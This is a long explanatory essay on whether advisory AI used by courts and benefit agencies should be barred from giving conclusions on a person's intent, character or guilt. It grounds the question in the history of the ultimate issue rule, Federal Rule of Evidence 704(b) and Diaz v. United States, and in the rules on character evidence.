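# Should advisory AI be barred from judging intent, character and guilt?

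## What is an ultimate issue, and where does advisory AI meet one?

In the law of evidence, an ultimate issue is a question that a court must answer to decide a case, such as whether the powder was cocaine or whether the accused meant to kill. Lawyers have argued for more than a century over how close a witness may come to answering that question before the jury does. The argument now extends to software, because courts, tribunals and benefit agencies take advice from artificial intelligence, and a modern language model will readily write a paragraph on what a person intended, what sort of person she is, or how much she is to blame. Whether the law should forbid such conclusions depends partly on the reasons for the old rules on human witnesses, and partly on how judges and officials use the software's output.

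"Advisory AI" means any system whose output informs a human who then makes the legal decision. A system that decides by itself raises different problems.

### How a case gets decided

Adjudication means deciding a dispute or charge about a particular person by applying rules to facts. Lawyers call the person or group that decides the facts the trier of fact. In a serious criminal trial in the United States or England, this is usually a jury. In a trial without a jury it is the judge, and in a dispute over benefits it is often an official called a hearing officer.

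Legal rules break down into elements, which are facts that one side must prove for a charge or a defence to succeed. Theft, for instance, requires that the thing taken belonged to someone else, and a prosecutor who cannot prove this loses, however badly the defendant behaved. Most serious crimes also have a mental element, or mens rea, which is the state of mind the crime requires.

In an invented case, Ms Hale works shifts in a warehouse and receives a monthly food benefit. Every six months the agency sends her a form asking what she earns in a month before tax. On four forms in a row she has written $1,450, just under the programme's limit of $1,500, but payroll records show that she earned $1,700. The agency accuses her of knowingly under-reporting her earnings. She answers that she wrote down what reached her bank account each month because she thought the form asked for that. Nobody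 disputes that the four figures are wrong, so the only element in dispute is whether she knew they were wrong. If the hearing officer believes her, she only has to repay the benefits she should not have received. If not, the agency also bars her from the programme for a year, and a prosecutor might bring a criminal charge on the same facts.

Real hearings look much like this. In *Decision of State Hearing Officer* (2024), Signore, a hearing officer for West Virginia's Board of Review, ruled on the case of a woman who had listed only herself and her son on her applications for food benefits. The agency said her husband also lived with them, citing his driving licence, the post office and his employer, and sought repayment of $13,146.68. She signed a repayment agreement, adding by hand "Facts? = accusations, thus signing under duress", and did not attend the hearing. In West Virginia, both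 unintentional and intentional violations create a debt, but only intentional ones lead to disqualification. The state had to prove an intentional violation by clear and convincing evidence, a standard stricter than "more likely than not" and looser than the criminal "beyond reasonable doubt". Every form she signed included an acknowledgement that she understood the penalties for intentionally giving false information. Signore found an intentional violation and disqualified her for twelve months. The decision mentions no AI, and the address and wage evidence came from ordinary record checks. Signore had to infer from documents what the woman intended when she filled in the forms.

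### Grades of guilty mind

The definitions of mental states that most American law students learn come from the Model Penal Code, a template for legislatures that the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962. The Code is not law, but England's *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022) found that twenty-five states have provisions on mental states that show its influence. UMKC's *Model Penal Code*, a selection that the University of Missouri–Kansas City's law school keeps online, lists four grades of mental state, from most to least blameworthy.

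Under the Code, a person acts purposely (or intentionally, which means the same) when her conscious object is to behave in a certain way or bring about a certain result. She acts knowingly when she is aware that the relevant circumstance exists, or is practically certain that the result will follow. She acts recklessly when she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently when she should be aware of such a risk but is not. Both recklessness and negligence require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave.

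Ms Hale's paperwork would be the same whichever of these definitions she met. She acted purposely if she wrote $1,450 in order to mislead the agency, and knowingly if she was aware the form called for $1,700, whatever her aim. She was reckless if it crossed her mind that "earnings" might mean pay before tax and she put down the smaller figure without checking. If that possibility never crossed her mind, though any careful reader would have seen it, she was at most negligent.

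The Code also provides that proof of a higher grade satisfies a lower one, so a prosecutor who needs only recklessness can win by proving knowledge. A person counts as knowing a fact if she is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless she actually believes that it does not. A strong suspicion about the form could therefore be enough to prove that Ms Hale acted knowingly, but a sincere mistake, even a foolish one, would mean that she did not.

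The Code's drafters called these grades "kinds of culpability". Lawyers ordinarily use the word more broadly, to mean how much blame a person deserves for what she did, which can also depend on hardship, motive or a clean record. Much still depends on the mental element. In England and Wales, a claimant who knowingly makes a false statement to get benefits faces up to three months in prison, while one who does so dishonestly faces up to seven years.

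### Witnesses, experts and the person who decides

An ordinary witness reports what she saw or heard. An expert witness may also offer an opinion, because she has training that the trier of fact lacks. Her opinion is still only evidence. The other side can cross-examine her or call a rival expert, and the trier of fact may accept part of her testimony or none of it. The trier of fact makes the decision and is responsible for it.

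Sometimes an expert cannot help without addressing the ultimate issue. *§ 24.06 Ultimate Issue Rule*, from a treatise on evidence, gives the example of a chemist who identifies powder seized by police as cocaine. The chemist's opinion addresses an element of the crime, but it is "both desirable and necessary". American federal courts therefore allow most opinions on ultimate issues. But Rule 704(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence forbids an expert in a criminal case to give an opinion on whether the defendant had the mental state that the crime requires.

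Experts who may not state the ultimate conclusion often stop one step before it, at a penultimate conclusion. The article *Ultimate Issue Issue* uses the insanity defence as an example. An expert who says the defendant was insane is stating an ultimate conclusion, because it settles the legal question. A penultimate conclusion is phrased in the terms of the legal test and can be very close to the ultimate one, such as the conclusion that the defendant's illness kept her from understanding that her act was wrong.

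### Two ways in for advisory AI

Advisory AI can enter Ms Hale's case as evidence. The agency's lawyer might submit a report from a fraud-detection program and argue that it proves her knowledge. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* gives the example of a malpractice suit in which one party offers an AI system's diagnostic report, without an expert witness, to show that the doctor missed something. Ms Hale receives a copy of any such evidence, and she can dispute its accuracy or ask the hearing officer to disregard it.

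The same program can also serve as a decision aid. The evening before the hearing, the hearing officer might upload the file to an assistant and ask for a summary, or ask outright whether the under-reporting looks deliberate. Ms Hale may never learn that this happened. EDRM's *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, a set of guidelines for judges, warns that a judge who takes information, analysis or advice from an AI tool risks relying on material from outside the case that the parties have had no chance to address or rebut.

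Baker and Hobart's *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), part of the American federal judges' reference manual on science, describes two roles for a judge. The judge is an "evidentiary gatekeeper", who decides whether to admit an AI's output, and also a potential "AI consumer", who may rely on such output when deciding bail, probation or a sentence. Baker and Hobart want judges to ask whether an algorithm, a human or some combination of the two made any "judicial decision", and whether the record would let a higher court review it. The answer is usually clear when a party offers the output as evidence in open court, but much less clear when the judge is the one relying on it.

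There are only rough figures on how often judges use AI as consumers. In December 2025 researchers at Northwestern University approached a random sample of 502 federal judges, and 112 replied. More than 60% of those had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work and 22.4% did so weekly or daily, mostly for legal research, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). Fewer than 5% used AI to inform or make decisions, as Law360 reported in *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. The low response rate makes these figures uncertain. The categories are also hard to separate. For example, 15.5% used AI mainly to review documents, but a summary of Ms Hale's file that contains the words "the claimant concealed part of her income" already contains a judgment about her state of mind.

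Lawmakers had only witnesses in mind when they wrote the old restrictions. The current text of Rule 704(b), in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, binds "an expert witness" in "a criminal case". Ms Hale's benefits hearing is not a criminal case, and an assistant on the hearing officer's laptop is not a witness. The older rule against character evidence likewise governs what parties may put before a trier of fact, and mostly stops them from using someone's character to show what she did. The main American attempt at a new rule also covers only what parties offer. Rule 707, in the *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. By late 2026 officials were edging towards shelving the project, as Law360 reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As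 Attys, Judges Protest*.

### What an AI could put in front of the hearing officer

The possible outputs about Ms Hale form a sequence from the bare record to the ultimate issue, with character and culpability as two separate branches.

| Output | What it might read | What the hearing officer still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Records | "Four forms give $1,450 a month; payroll gives $1,700." | Whether the records are right, and everything about her mind |
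| Pattern | "All four reported figures fall just below the $1,500 limit." | Whether the pattern has an innocent cause |
| Group statistic | "Most claimants with this pattern knew their figures were false." | Whether she is like most of them |
| Penultimate opinion | "She understood the form." | Whether she understood it and still made a mistake |
| Ultimate issue | "She knowingly lied." | Only whether to agree |
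| Character (branch) | "She is dishonest." | Whether she was dishonest this time |
| Culpability (branch) | "She deserves the heavier penalty." | Only whether to agree |

Statements on the low rungs can still point towards guilt. All four of Ms Hale's figures fall just below the limit, which suggests a motive, but they also match her take-home pay, which suggests a misreading. A program that reports only the first pattern pushes the hearing officer towards a finding of guilt, even if it never mentions her state of mind.

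A group statistic describes other people. Suppose that eighty of a hundred earlier claimants with the same pattern as Ms Hale knew what they were doing. That figure may be a fair guide to how an agency should assign its investigators, but it does not show whether she belongs with the eighty or the twenty. Nobody could observe directly what the earlier claimants knew, so "knew" can only mean that a hearing officer found that they knew, or that they admitted it.

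"She knowingly lied" doesn't follow from "she understood the form", though the inference looks small and in many cases a hearing officer would make it without noticing. Ms Hale could have understood that the form asked for pay before tax, copied the wrong line from a payslip by mistake, and then carried the figure forward from each form to the next.

The statement that she is dishonest belongs on a branch because it isn't about any particular form or month. It bears on the case only through what lawyers call the propensity inference, which is reasoning from the sort of person she is to the conclusion that she did it. Culpability branches off at the top of the ladder, since anyone giving a view on the penalty assumes that she lied and judges how bad it was.

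The questions are which of these seven outputs the law should forbid, if any, whether the answer is the same for evidence as for a decision aid, and whom the ban should bind. It could bind the party who offers the output, and a judge would enforce it by refusing to admit the report. It could bind the person who decides. Quebec's courts have chosen that course, according to Lee's *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (2026), in joint guidelines that forbid judges to use generative AI to analyse facts, assess credibility or determine the outcome. Such a rule may also need to cover the people around the decision-maker. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies in England and Wales, covers clerks, judicial assistants and legal advisers as well as judges. Or the ban could bind the company that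 builds the system and the agency that buys it, so that the software would not produce the sentence "she knowingly lied" for the agency's lawyer or the hearing officer.

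## What may an expert not say about a defendant's mind?

In 1900, many American state courts barred every witness, expert or not, from stating a conclusion on an ultimate issue, so a ban on saying "she knowingly lied" would not have surprised a trial judge. The problem had arisen in England much earlier. In 1760 Lord Ferrers, defending himself against a murder charge in the House of Lords, asked a Dr Monroe whether he thought Ferrers was insane. The Crown objected that this asked for the doctor's opinion "on the result of the evidence". The Lords agreed, though they would allow the question if Monroe explained the facts behind his opinion. Monroe said that Ferrers was insane, but the Lords convicted Ferrers. The story comes from Buchanan's *Psychiatric Evidence on the Ultimate Issue* (2006), a review of the case law by a Yale psychiatrist.

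### The old rule and its abandonment

Judges defended the rule by saying that a witness who answers the jury's question takes over the jury's job. In 1873 an Illinois court, in a dispute between railway companies, feared that jurors would have "no other duty but that of recording" the witness's findings. Courts drew fine distinctions in applying the rule. Justice Clarence Thomas gave examples in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Diaz v. United States* (2024), the leading modern decision on the subject. A Michigan witness in 1933 could say that a patient's condition might have resulted from malpractice, but not that it had. An Iowa witness in 1899 could describe a dead woman's state of mind when she signed her will, but not say whether she had the mental capacity to make one.

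In 1901 Learned Hand, later a famous federal judge, complained that jurors had no means of choosing between experts who disagreed, since a jury able to tell which expert was right would not have needed one. English courts had once summoned juries of merchants to settle trading disputes, or asked specialists to advise the court directly. The problem arose when the parties began to call their own experts. Hand wanted a panel of experts to hear the rival witnesses and give the jury a single opinion.

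By then the rule already had critics, who argued that jurors can always disbelieve a witness and that the rule shut out help where jurors most needed it. A 1942 Iowa case illustrates their argument. A farmer's turkeys had died in great numbers after he fed them a product called "E Emulsion", and the jury had only to decide what killed them. The trial judge let an expert on turkeys blame the feed. Iowa's supreme court upheld the judge and overruled six of its own leading cases to do so, according to *Deceptions to the Rule on Ultimate Issue Testimony* (2006), a commentary on Buchanan's review.

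Congress enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975, and Rule 704 ended the federal courts' ban on opinions about the ultimate issue. The drafters wrote in their note, reprinted in the U.S. Code (2010), that their approach was to admit opinions "when helpful to the trier of fact". They complained that the old rule had produced oddly roundabout testimony. A witness could call a defendant sane or insane, for example, but not say whether he could tell right from wrong. As the law-review note *Federal Rule of Evidence 704(b)* (2015) points out, a judge could still exclude an opinion that would "merely tell the jury what result to reach", but only because it was unhelpful, not because it addressed the ultimate issue. The new rule had no exceptions, even for opinions about mental states.

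### Hinckley and the exception of 1984

In March 1981 John Hinckley shot and wounded President Ronald Reagan and three other men, hoping to impress the actress Jodie Foster. He pleaded insanity. Experts for the two sides gave the jury opposite opinions on whether he was sane, and in 1982 it found him not guilty by reason of insanity. The verdict caused an outcry. In October 1984 Congress narrowed the insanity defence in federal courts, moved the burden of proving it to the defendant, and added an exception to Rule 704.

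That exception, Rule 704(b), now provides that in a criminal case "an expert witness must not state an opinion about whether ..." that is an element of the charge or of a defence. It leaves those matters to "the trier of fact alone."

The rule would let an expert testify at Ms Hale's benefits hearing that she knew her figures were false, but not at a criminal trial over the same four forms. At the trial it would bind only experts (whether a computer program can count as one is a separate question), so it would not bar a colleague's account of what she had said about the forms. It also covers only the mental states that the charge or the defence requires. A psychiatrist could tell the jury that Ms Hale was depressed when she filled in the forms, because depression is not an element of fraud.

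Congress was worried about psychiatrists when it wrote the exception, but it used the words "expert witness", and most federal courts apply them to experts of every kind. Because insanity pleas are rare, most disputes over the exception now concern police officers, accountants and other experts with no training in psychology.

### The reasons Congress gave

The committees of the two houses gave different reasons. The House committee accepted that psychiatrists can help jurors understand a defendant's illness. But it wrote that "no person can be said to have expertise" in "the legal and moral decision involved", so a psychiatrist was no better qualified than anyone else on the ultimate issue. It likewise argued that medical training does not qualify or authorise a doctor to weigh society's security against an individual's liberty when deciding whether to confine a dangerous person to hospital.

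The Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Senate Report No. 98-225* (1983) says the ban is meant to end "the confusing spectacle of competing expert witnesses" who contradict each other on the legal conclusion. The committee relied on the American Psychiatric Association, which had itself asked for the restriction. The Association argued that a psychiatrist who must answer yes or no to a legal question makes "a leap in logic" from medical concepts to legal or moral ones, such as free will. It added that psychiatrists on opposite sides of an insanity trial often agree about the nature and even the extent of the illness. If so, barring experts from answering the legal question would remove much of the contradiction and keep most of the medical testimony. The committee extended the ban beyond insanity to every mental state that matters to the legal result, such as premeditation in a homicide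 case.

The House committee's reason applies better to insanity than to knowledge. Whether a sick man "appreciated" that his act was wrong is partly a value judgment, because it depends on how much appreciation the law ought to demand. Whether a driver knew that there were drugs in her car doors is a question of fact, however hard it is to answer. Some legal scholars have therefore proposed, as Buchanan reports, that experts should be free to address the elements of a crime and barred only from addressing those of a defence. The Senate committee's reason applies only when experts disagree, yet the rule also restricts an expert whom nobody contradicts. The rule also leaves Hand's problem largely unsolved, since rival experts may still disagree about the diagnosis and the jury must still choose between them.

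It was also unclear whether insanity trials were much of a problem nationally. *Federal Rule of Evidence 704(b)* cites a survey of forty-nine counties in eight states, in which defendants pleaded insanity in about 0.9% of cases and succeeded in roughly a quarter of those. A dissent in the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Lyons* (1984) found "little or no support" in the available data for the popular fear that insanity trials were a "circus" of experts confusing a naive jury. The survey shows that insanity pleas were rare, but not whether opposing psychiatrists confused the jurors who heard them, which psychologists have since tried to test by experiment.

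Rudolph Giuliani, then the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, predicted that without a conclusion the testimony would be "all gobbledygook". Senators heard a subtler objection when they discussed a hypothetical mother who had killed her son believing he was Satan. The psychiatrist Seymour Halleck told them that his job would be to find out whether she had truly mistaken her son for Satan. Senator Arlen Specter asked whether a finding that she had would necessarily also be a finding that she did not intend to kill her child. If the jury believes the opinion the expert is allowed to give, it has hardly anything left to decide.

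### Ways round the rule

Lawyers have made use of that ever since, most simply by having the expert stop one inference short of saying what the defendant knew. In *United States v. Richard* (1992), an undercover agent had posed as a supplier and arranged to sell 300 pounds of marijuana to a man who arrived with four companions. The agent testified that no dealer in a deal of that size would bring four people "that don't know anything about it". The Tenth Circuit, one of the regional federal appeals courts, allowed this because the agent had only implied that these defendants knew, and had left the jury to draw that conclusion.

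The Ninth Circuit adopted a stricter test, which excludes an opinion if the forbidden conclusion necessarily follows from it. Its leading case, *United States v. Morales* (1997), is close to Ms Hale's. Prosecutors accused Morales of wilfully making false entries in a union's ledger, and she wanted an accountant to testify about how well she understood bookkeeping. The trial judge refused, but the appeals court reversed because the jury would still have to decide whether she had falsified the ledger on purpose, whatever it found about her grasp of bookkeeping. An opinion that Ms Hale did or did not understand the form would pass the same test.

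The Seventh and Eighth Circuits have asked instead what the opinion is based on. In *United States v. Wells* (2013), a drug agent had studied pharmacy logs of sales of pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine used to make methamphetamine. He told the jury that the pills in the logs were being bought to make the drug. This came very close to stating the buyers' purpose, but the Eighth Circuit allowed it because the agent relied on his knowledge of buying patterns and claimed no special insight into Wells's thoughts. Much fraud-detection software also works from patterns in records.

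The commonest devices, apart from these inferences, involve small changes of wording. Most of the examples below come from Buchanan.

| Device | Allowed | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping short of the legal term | The illness would "affect" a person's ability to see that an act was wrong (1990) | The defendant "was well aware" (1986) |
| A hypothetical that copies the facts | Whether a person with the defendant's condition, who had drunk as much beer as he had, could form the intent (1993) | Whether a person with the defendant's exact clinical history could see that the act was wrong (1990) |
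| Hedging | His behaviour was "consistent with" knowing that he was doing wrong (1993) | His mental state made an intent to defraud "unlikely" (1998) |

The Eleventh Circuit called the 1990 question about an identical clinical history "a thinly veiled hypothetical". A hypothetical person has to resemble the defendant for the answer to be useful, but the closer the resemblance, the closer the answer comes to an opinion about the defendant.

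Courts have kept experts from saying that a defendant could not have formed an intent. Suppose a defence lawyer asks a psychiatrist whether the defendant, given her illness, could have formed the intent to steal. A "yes" would leave the issue open, since many people could intend a theft and do not. Only a "no" would help the defence much, but it would settle the issue, because a person who could not have formed an intent did not have one. In 1987 the Tenth Circuit ruled that an expert could not testify that the defendant's dependent personality would have prevented the intent. The Seventh Circuit excluded the question itself that year, because a "no" would settle the issue.

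The rule can also mean that a jury hears only part of an expert's opinion. In *United States v. West* (1992) a camera filmed the defendant robbing a bank, and police caught him still masked and carrying the money. A psychiatrist concluded that West had a severe disorder on the day of the robbery but had understood that robbery was wrong. Under Rule 704(b) the jury could hear the diagnosis but not the psychiatrist's view that it made no legal difference. *Federal Rule of Evidence 704(b)* uses the case to argue for repealing the rule. Buchanan found no sign that the appeal courts were becoming more consistent, and suggested that much of the harm would disappear if experts showed how they reached their opinions, which is much the same as what the Lords had asked of Ferrers in 1760.

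### Fifty-four pounds of methamphetamine

The Supreme Court took up the rule in *Diaz*. In August 2020 Delilah Diaz drove up to a border crossing from Mexico, and an officer trying to lower one of her rear windows heard a crunch inside the door. Officers found 56 packages of methamphetamine in the car, weighing just over 54 pounds and worth about $368,550 at retail. Diaz said the car belonged to her boyfriend, whom she had seen two or three times at most. She did not know his phone number or where he lived. Her defence was that she was what lawyers call a "blind mule", a courier who did not know what she was carrying. The charge required proof that she transported the drugs knowingly.

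The prosecution called Andrew Flood, a Homeland Security agent, as an expert on how Mexican trafficking organisations work. Flood had never interviewed Diaz and had no part in her case. The trial judge would not let him say that all couriers know about the drugs, but did let him say that most do. Flood said that an organisation that uses an unknowing driver cannot be sure where its drugs will end up or how it will get them back. Under cross-examination he agreed that organisations sometimes use such drivers. The jury convicted Diaz, and the judge sentenced her to seven years.

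Six justices upheld the conviction. Justice Thomas wrote for them that the rule covers only opinions about "the defendant", and that Diaz "may or may not be like most drug couriers". An expert who describes everyone in a group does give an opinion about each member. If an expert at an arson trial testified that all people in the defendant's position start fires maliciously, that would break the rule even if the expert never named the defendant. Testimony about "most" people in a group leaves the jury to decide whether the defendant is like the majority. On that reasoning, the agent in *Richard*, who said that no dealer would bring unknowing companions, probably broke the rule.

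Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. He read "about" to mean "concerning", its ordinary sense, so that the rule forbids any expert opinion concerning whether the defendant knew, however certain the expert is. Flood could not have said that Diaz "most likely knew", and nobody in the case argued that he could. Gorsuch could not see how the statement became lawful when Flood made it about most people in Diaz's position and the prosecutor then urged the jury to find that she was like most people. He also asked how the Court would treat an expert who said that couriers "almost always" know, or that 99% of them do. He recalled that government agents used to testify that *all* couriers know, and often got away with it, until too much evidence of blind mules came to light.

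Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority but wrote separately to stress that defendants can use this kind of testimony too. Diaz had called a car mechanic, who said that a driver could not have known about the drugs. A psychiatrist may tell a jury that people with schizophrenia as severe as the defendant's generally do not appreciate that violence they commit is wrong. Experts may also explain how women who have suffered domestic abuse typically react to a threat, which can support a claim of self-defence. Jackson relied on cross-examination, jury instructions and the other rules of evidence to prevent misuse. Gorsuch hoped that those other rules would keep out testimony like Flood's, and expected that otherwise each side would find an expert to say what "most" couriers know. Juries would then face rival experts again, which the Senate committee had wanted to prevent, though the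 experts would now be disagreeing about couriers in general.

Forensic psychiatrists have reason to prefer the majority's view, and *Addressing Mental States in Expert Witness Testimony* (2025), a commentary in their professional journal, welcomes the decision for preserving their role. Between her conviction and her sentencing, Diaz confessed that she had invented the boyfriend and had smuggled drugs before. The jury was right about her, but that is no evidence that Flood's testimony was valuable, because he would have said the same at the trial of a real blind mule.

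### What "most" leaves open

An example with invented numbers shows how much the majority left for the jury to decide. Suppose that 90% of couriers caught at the border know what they are carrying, so the odds that a courier knows are 9 to 1. Suppose too that the defendant was recently bereaved and was driving a car lent by a new boyfriend, and that such circumstances are six times more common among unknowing couriers than among knowing ones. Dividing the odds by six gives 1.5 to 1, which is a 60% probability that she knew.

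The same calculation can be done with numbers of people. Of 1,000 couriers, 900 know and 100 do not. If her circumstances apply to 10% of those who know and 60% of those who do not, they apply to 90 knowing couriers and 60 unknowing ones. Of these 150 people, 90 know, which is again 60%. She is still more likely than not to have known, but 60% is far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Other evidence can raise the odds again. If she also had a locked phone that she would not explain, and that was three times as common among knowing couriers as among unknowing ones, the odds would rise to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. This assumes that, within each group, the phone and the other circumstances are unrelated. Prosecutors had evidence of this sort against Diaz, and Gorsuch thought they therefore did not need Flood's testimony.

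The word "most" also covers a wide range. Flood gave no figure, and "most couriers know" is true whether 51% or 99% of them know. For the bereaved woman with the borrowed car, before the phone is considered, starting from 51% gives a probability of about 15% that she knew, and starting from 99% gives about 94%. Thomas was right that "most" never settles whether a defendant knew, as "all" does, but Gorsuch was also right that an expert who says 99% has nearly settled it. The majority did not say how high a figure an expert may give.

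The 90% figure, like any count of what earlier benefit claimants knew, would have to rest on confessions, past findings of guilt and agents' impressions. Gorsuch noticed that this can become circular. If an agent's testimony that most couriers know what they are carrying helps to convict someone, that conviction counts as another courier who knew, and the next agent can rely on it.

### England, Canada and Australia

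None of these three countries has a rule like 704(b), which singles out the accused's state of mind. English judges gradually abandoned the general rule against expert opinions on the ultimate issue, and Parliament abolished it for civil cases in the Civil Evidence Act 1972. For criminal cases the usual authority is *R v Stockwell* (1993), in which an expert had compared a robber's face on film with the defendant's. The Court of Appeal observed that lawyers could bring a witness so close to the ultimate issue that the ban had become a matter of form. It let experts give their conclusion, provided that the judge tells jurors they need not accept it. The stronger restriction in England is that an expert must supply something the jury lacks. In *R v Turner* (1974) a man who had killed his girlfriend wanted a psychiatrist to explain how he would have reacted to her confession of infidelity. The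 court refused, because he was not mentally ill and jurors know how ordinary people react to stress. English law on insanity is almost the reverse of the American rule, because since 1991 a jury has needed evidence from at least two doctors to return a verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity.

Canada's Supreme Court gave up the general ban on opinions about the ultimate issue in *R v Graat* (1982), but in *R v Mohan* (1994) it told judges to examine an expert's opinion more strictly the closer it comes to that issue. Courts can still admit an opinion about the accused's own mind. In *R v Lavallee* (1990), a woman had shot her violent partner in the back of the head as he left the room, and pleaded self-defence. A psychiatrist testified that she had sincerely believed he would kill her that night. The Supreme Court held that the jury was entitled to hear this, and restored her acquittal.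 Rule 704(b) would probably have excluded that statement in an American federal court, because her belief was part of her defence.

Australia's Evidence Act 1995 governs the federal courts, and several states have copied it. Under section 80, an opinion is not inadmissible merely because it is about an ultimate issue. But section 79 requires the opinion to be based wholly or substantially on specialised knowledge that the witness has gained from training, study or experience. An Australian judge would therefore ask what training, study or experience enables an expert to know a courier's thoughts.

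## Why is character kept out of trials, and is a risk score a judgment of character?

Rule 704(b) limits what an expert may say about a defendant's mind at the time of the alleged crime. A second restriction covers evidence about the rest of the defendant's life, and it applies to ordinary witnesses and documents as well as experts. Suppose Ms Hale stands trial for fraud over her four forms, and three years earlier she admitted under-reporting her income to a housing programme. In an American federal court, the prosecutor may not use that admission to argue that she is a cheat and therefore probably cheated again, even though most people would want to know about it.

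### What Rule 404 forbids

Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states follow closely, bars evidence of a person's character, or of a trait such as dishonesty, when it is offered to prove that she acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. Rule 404(b) applies the same ban to her other crimes, wrongs and acts. Goode explains in *The Case for Abolishing the Civil Character-Evidence Rule* that the judge must exclude evidence if it helps to prove the charge only through the propensity inference, which is the inference that she acted in keeping with her character.

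A court may admit the same evidence if it proves something without that inference. *Rule 404. Character Evidence; Crimes or Other Acts* permits its use to prove, among other things, motive, plan, identity, knowledge or the absence of a mistake. Suppose the housing office closed Ms Hale's earlier case with a letter explaining that "earnings" means pay before tax. The letter tends to show that she knew what the word meant when she filled in the later forms, and a juror can reach that conclusion without any view about her honesty. But the juror now also knows about the earlier case. The judge would normally give a limiting instruction, telling jurors to consider the letter only as evidence of what she knew. Psychologists have used mock juries to test whether such instructions work.

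Goode describes a case in which two Miami-Dade police officers chased a car late at night and shot all three people in it, killing the driver and a passenger. The officers said they fired because the driver tried to run them over. The court let jurors hear about the driver's last felony conviction because it helped show that he had a motive to flee. He had a probation hearing the next day and could have been in trouble if the police had found him with his passengers, who were also on probation. But the jurors were not allowed to infer from the conviction that he was the sort of man who would drive at police officers.

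The rule has several exceptions, most of them in its own text, which the U.S. Code (2015) reprints. A criminal defendant may call witnesses to her good character, but the prosecutor may then respond with evidence of the opposite. The defendant may also offer evidence of a relevant trait of the alleged victim, such as a violent temper. In sexual assault cases, Rules 413 to 415 lift the ban and allow evidence of the defendant's past offences. Lawyers may also use past convictions to suggest that a witness, including a defendant who testifies, is untruthful.

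That last exception pressures defendants with records to stay silent. In May 2026 the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules voted 7–2 to narrow it by requiring that a conviction's value as evidence of untruthfulness *substantially* outweigh the harm to the defendant. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explained that many courts had misapplied the existing test and admitted convictions similar to the crime charged. The Justice Department voted for the change. It withdrew its support after the executive arm of the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body, intervened, according to Law360's *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag*.

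### Why keep a bad record from the jury?

A federal appeals court wrote in 1977 that a defendant should "be tried for what he did, not who he is". *Preserving the Presumption of Innocence*, in the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law, takes this as the principle behind the rule against character evidence. A person can answer a charge about a specific act by showing where she was or what she thought a form meant, but she can't defend her whole life in one trial. Another argument is that if a criminal record made conviction likely whatever a person did next, she would have less to gain by obeying the law.

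The classic statement of the practical reasons is in *Michelson v. United States* (1948), a bribery case. Justice Robert Jackson accepted that a bad record is relevant, but said it seemed to "weigh too much with the jury". Jurors are unlikely to notice one way this can happen. Police often look first at people with records, so a suspect may be in court partly because she has one. Innocent suspects will then tend to have records too, so a record distinguishes the guilty from the innocent less well than jurors suppose.

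Jurors may also convict someone, consciously or not, for what she did before. A juror who thinks a defendant belongs in prison anyway has less reason to worry about a wrongful conviction and may settle for weaker proof. Simon-Kerr (2023), in *A New Baseline for Character Evidence*, also cites the court's time, since a trial that admitted character evidence freely could turn into an inquiry into everything the parties had ever done.

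Simon-Kerr doubts that the rule against character evidence protects everyone equally. It most helps a defendant with no convictions whose clothes and manner suit a courtroom, because jurors will presume he is decent and hear nothing to the contrary. If a defendant has a record, the prosecution may raise it once he testifies, and jurors will judge his demeanour regardless of the rule. The usual concern is that jurors will give a defendant's past too much weight or punish him for it. Bavli (2023), in *Character Evidence as a Conduit for Implicit Bias*, argues that this omits another problem, that character evidence lets jurors' unconscious prejudices influence the verdict.

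### Propensity under another name

In *Trial by Character*, Bavli (2026) reviewed court decisions and found that as many as 40–48% of admissions under Rule 404(b) misapplied the rule and let in character evidence that it forbids. He calls the usual error the "permitted-purpose fallacy". The prosecutor names a purpose the rule permits, such as intent, and the judge admits the evidence without asking how the past act proves intent.

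In *United States v. Foster* (2016), an example given in the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law, the Ninth Circuit allowed an earlier drug conviction as proof that the defendant intended to distribute drugs found near him. It is hard to see how the conviction could show his intent except through the inference that a man who once dealt drugs is likely to be dealing them now. The drafting committee acknowledged in 2025 that courts commonly admit such evidence where its relevance arguably depends on "some propensity inference".

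Bavli's percentages depend on his own reading of the rule, and the judges would presumably defend some of those decisions. But his review covers the period after a 2020 amendment that made prosecutors state in advance the purpose of such evidence and the reasoning behind it, and he found that improper admissions remained common. An article in the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law proposes a stricter test, under which courts would admit a past conviction only if its value as proof substantially outweighed the prejudice it would cause. At present, the defence must show that the prejudice substantially outweighs the value to have the conviction excluded.

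A defendant's past is sometimes the best evidence of their state of mind. Ahmaud Arbery, an unarmed Black man, was out running in Georgia in 2020 when three white men pursued him and one of them shot him dead. At the federal hate-crimes trial, the government had to prove that the men acted because of his race, and it used evidence of their past racist acts. Rothstein and Coleman (2024) observe that such evidence can look both indispensable and plainly inadmissible, though they suggest a reading of the rule against character evidence that would allow it. Racism is both a motive for the attack and a character trait, and the rule treats the two differently.

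### Should the ban be narrower?

Goode would abolish the ban on character evidence in civil cases and let judges weigh each piece of it on its merits. He argues that the reasons for the ban, historical and modern, grew out of concern for criminal defendants, and that nobody has shown why they should govern a dispute over money. He cites the case of Alan Sandifer, a keen bow hunter who died when a metal rod on his bow went through his temple while he was alone in a room. His family blamed the bow's design, and the manufacturer thought he had put his head inside the bow while pulling the string. An expert thought the two explanations equally likely on the physical evidence. Six people were ready to testify that Sandifer was careful with bows, but the court excluded their testimony and the family lost without a trial. Goode suggests that anyone deciding the case would want to hear from them.

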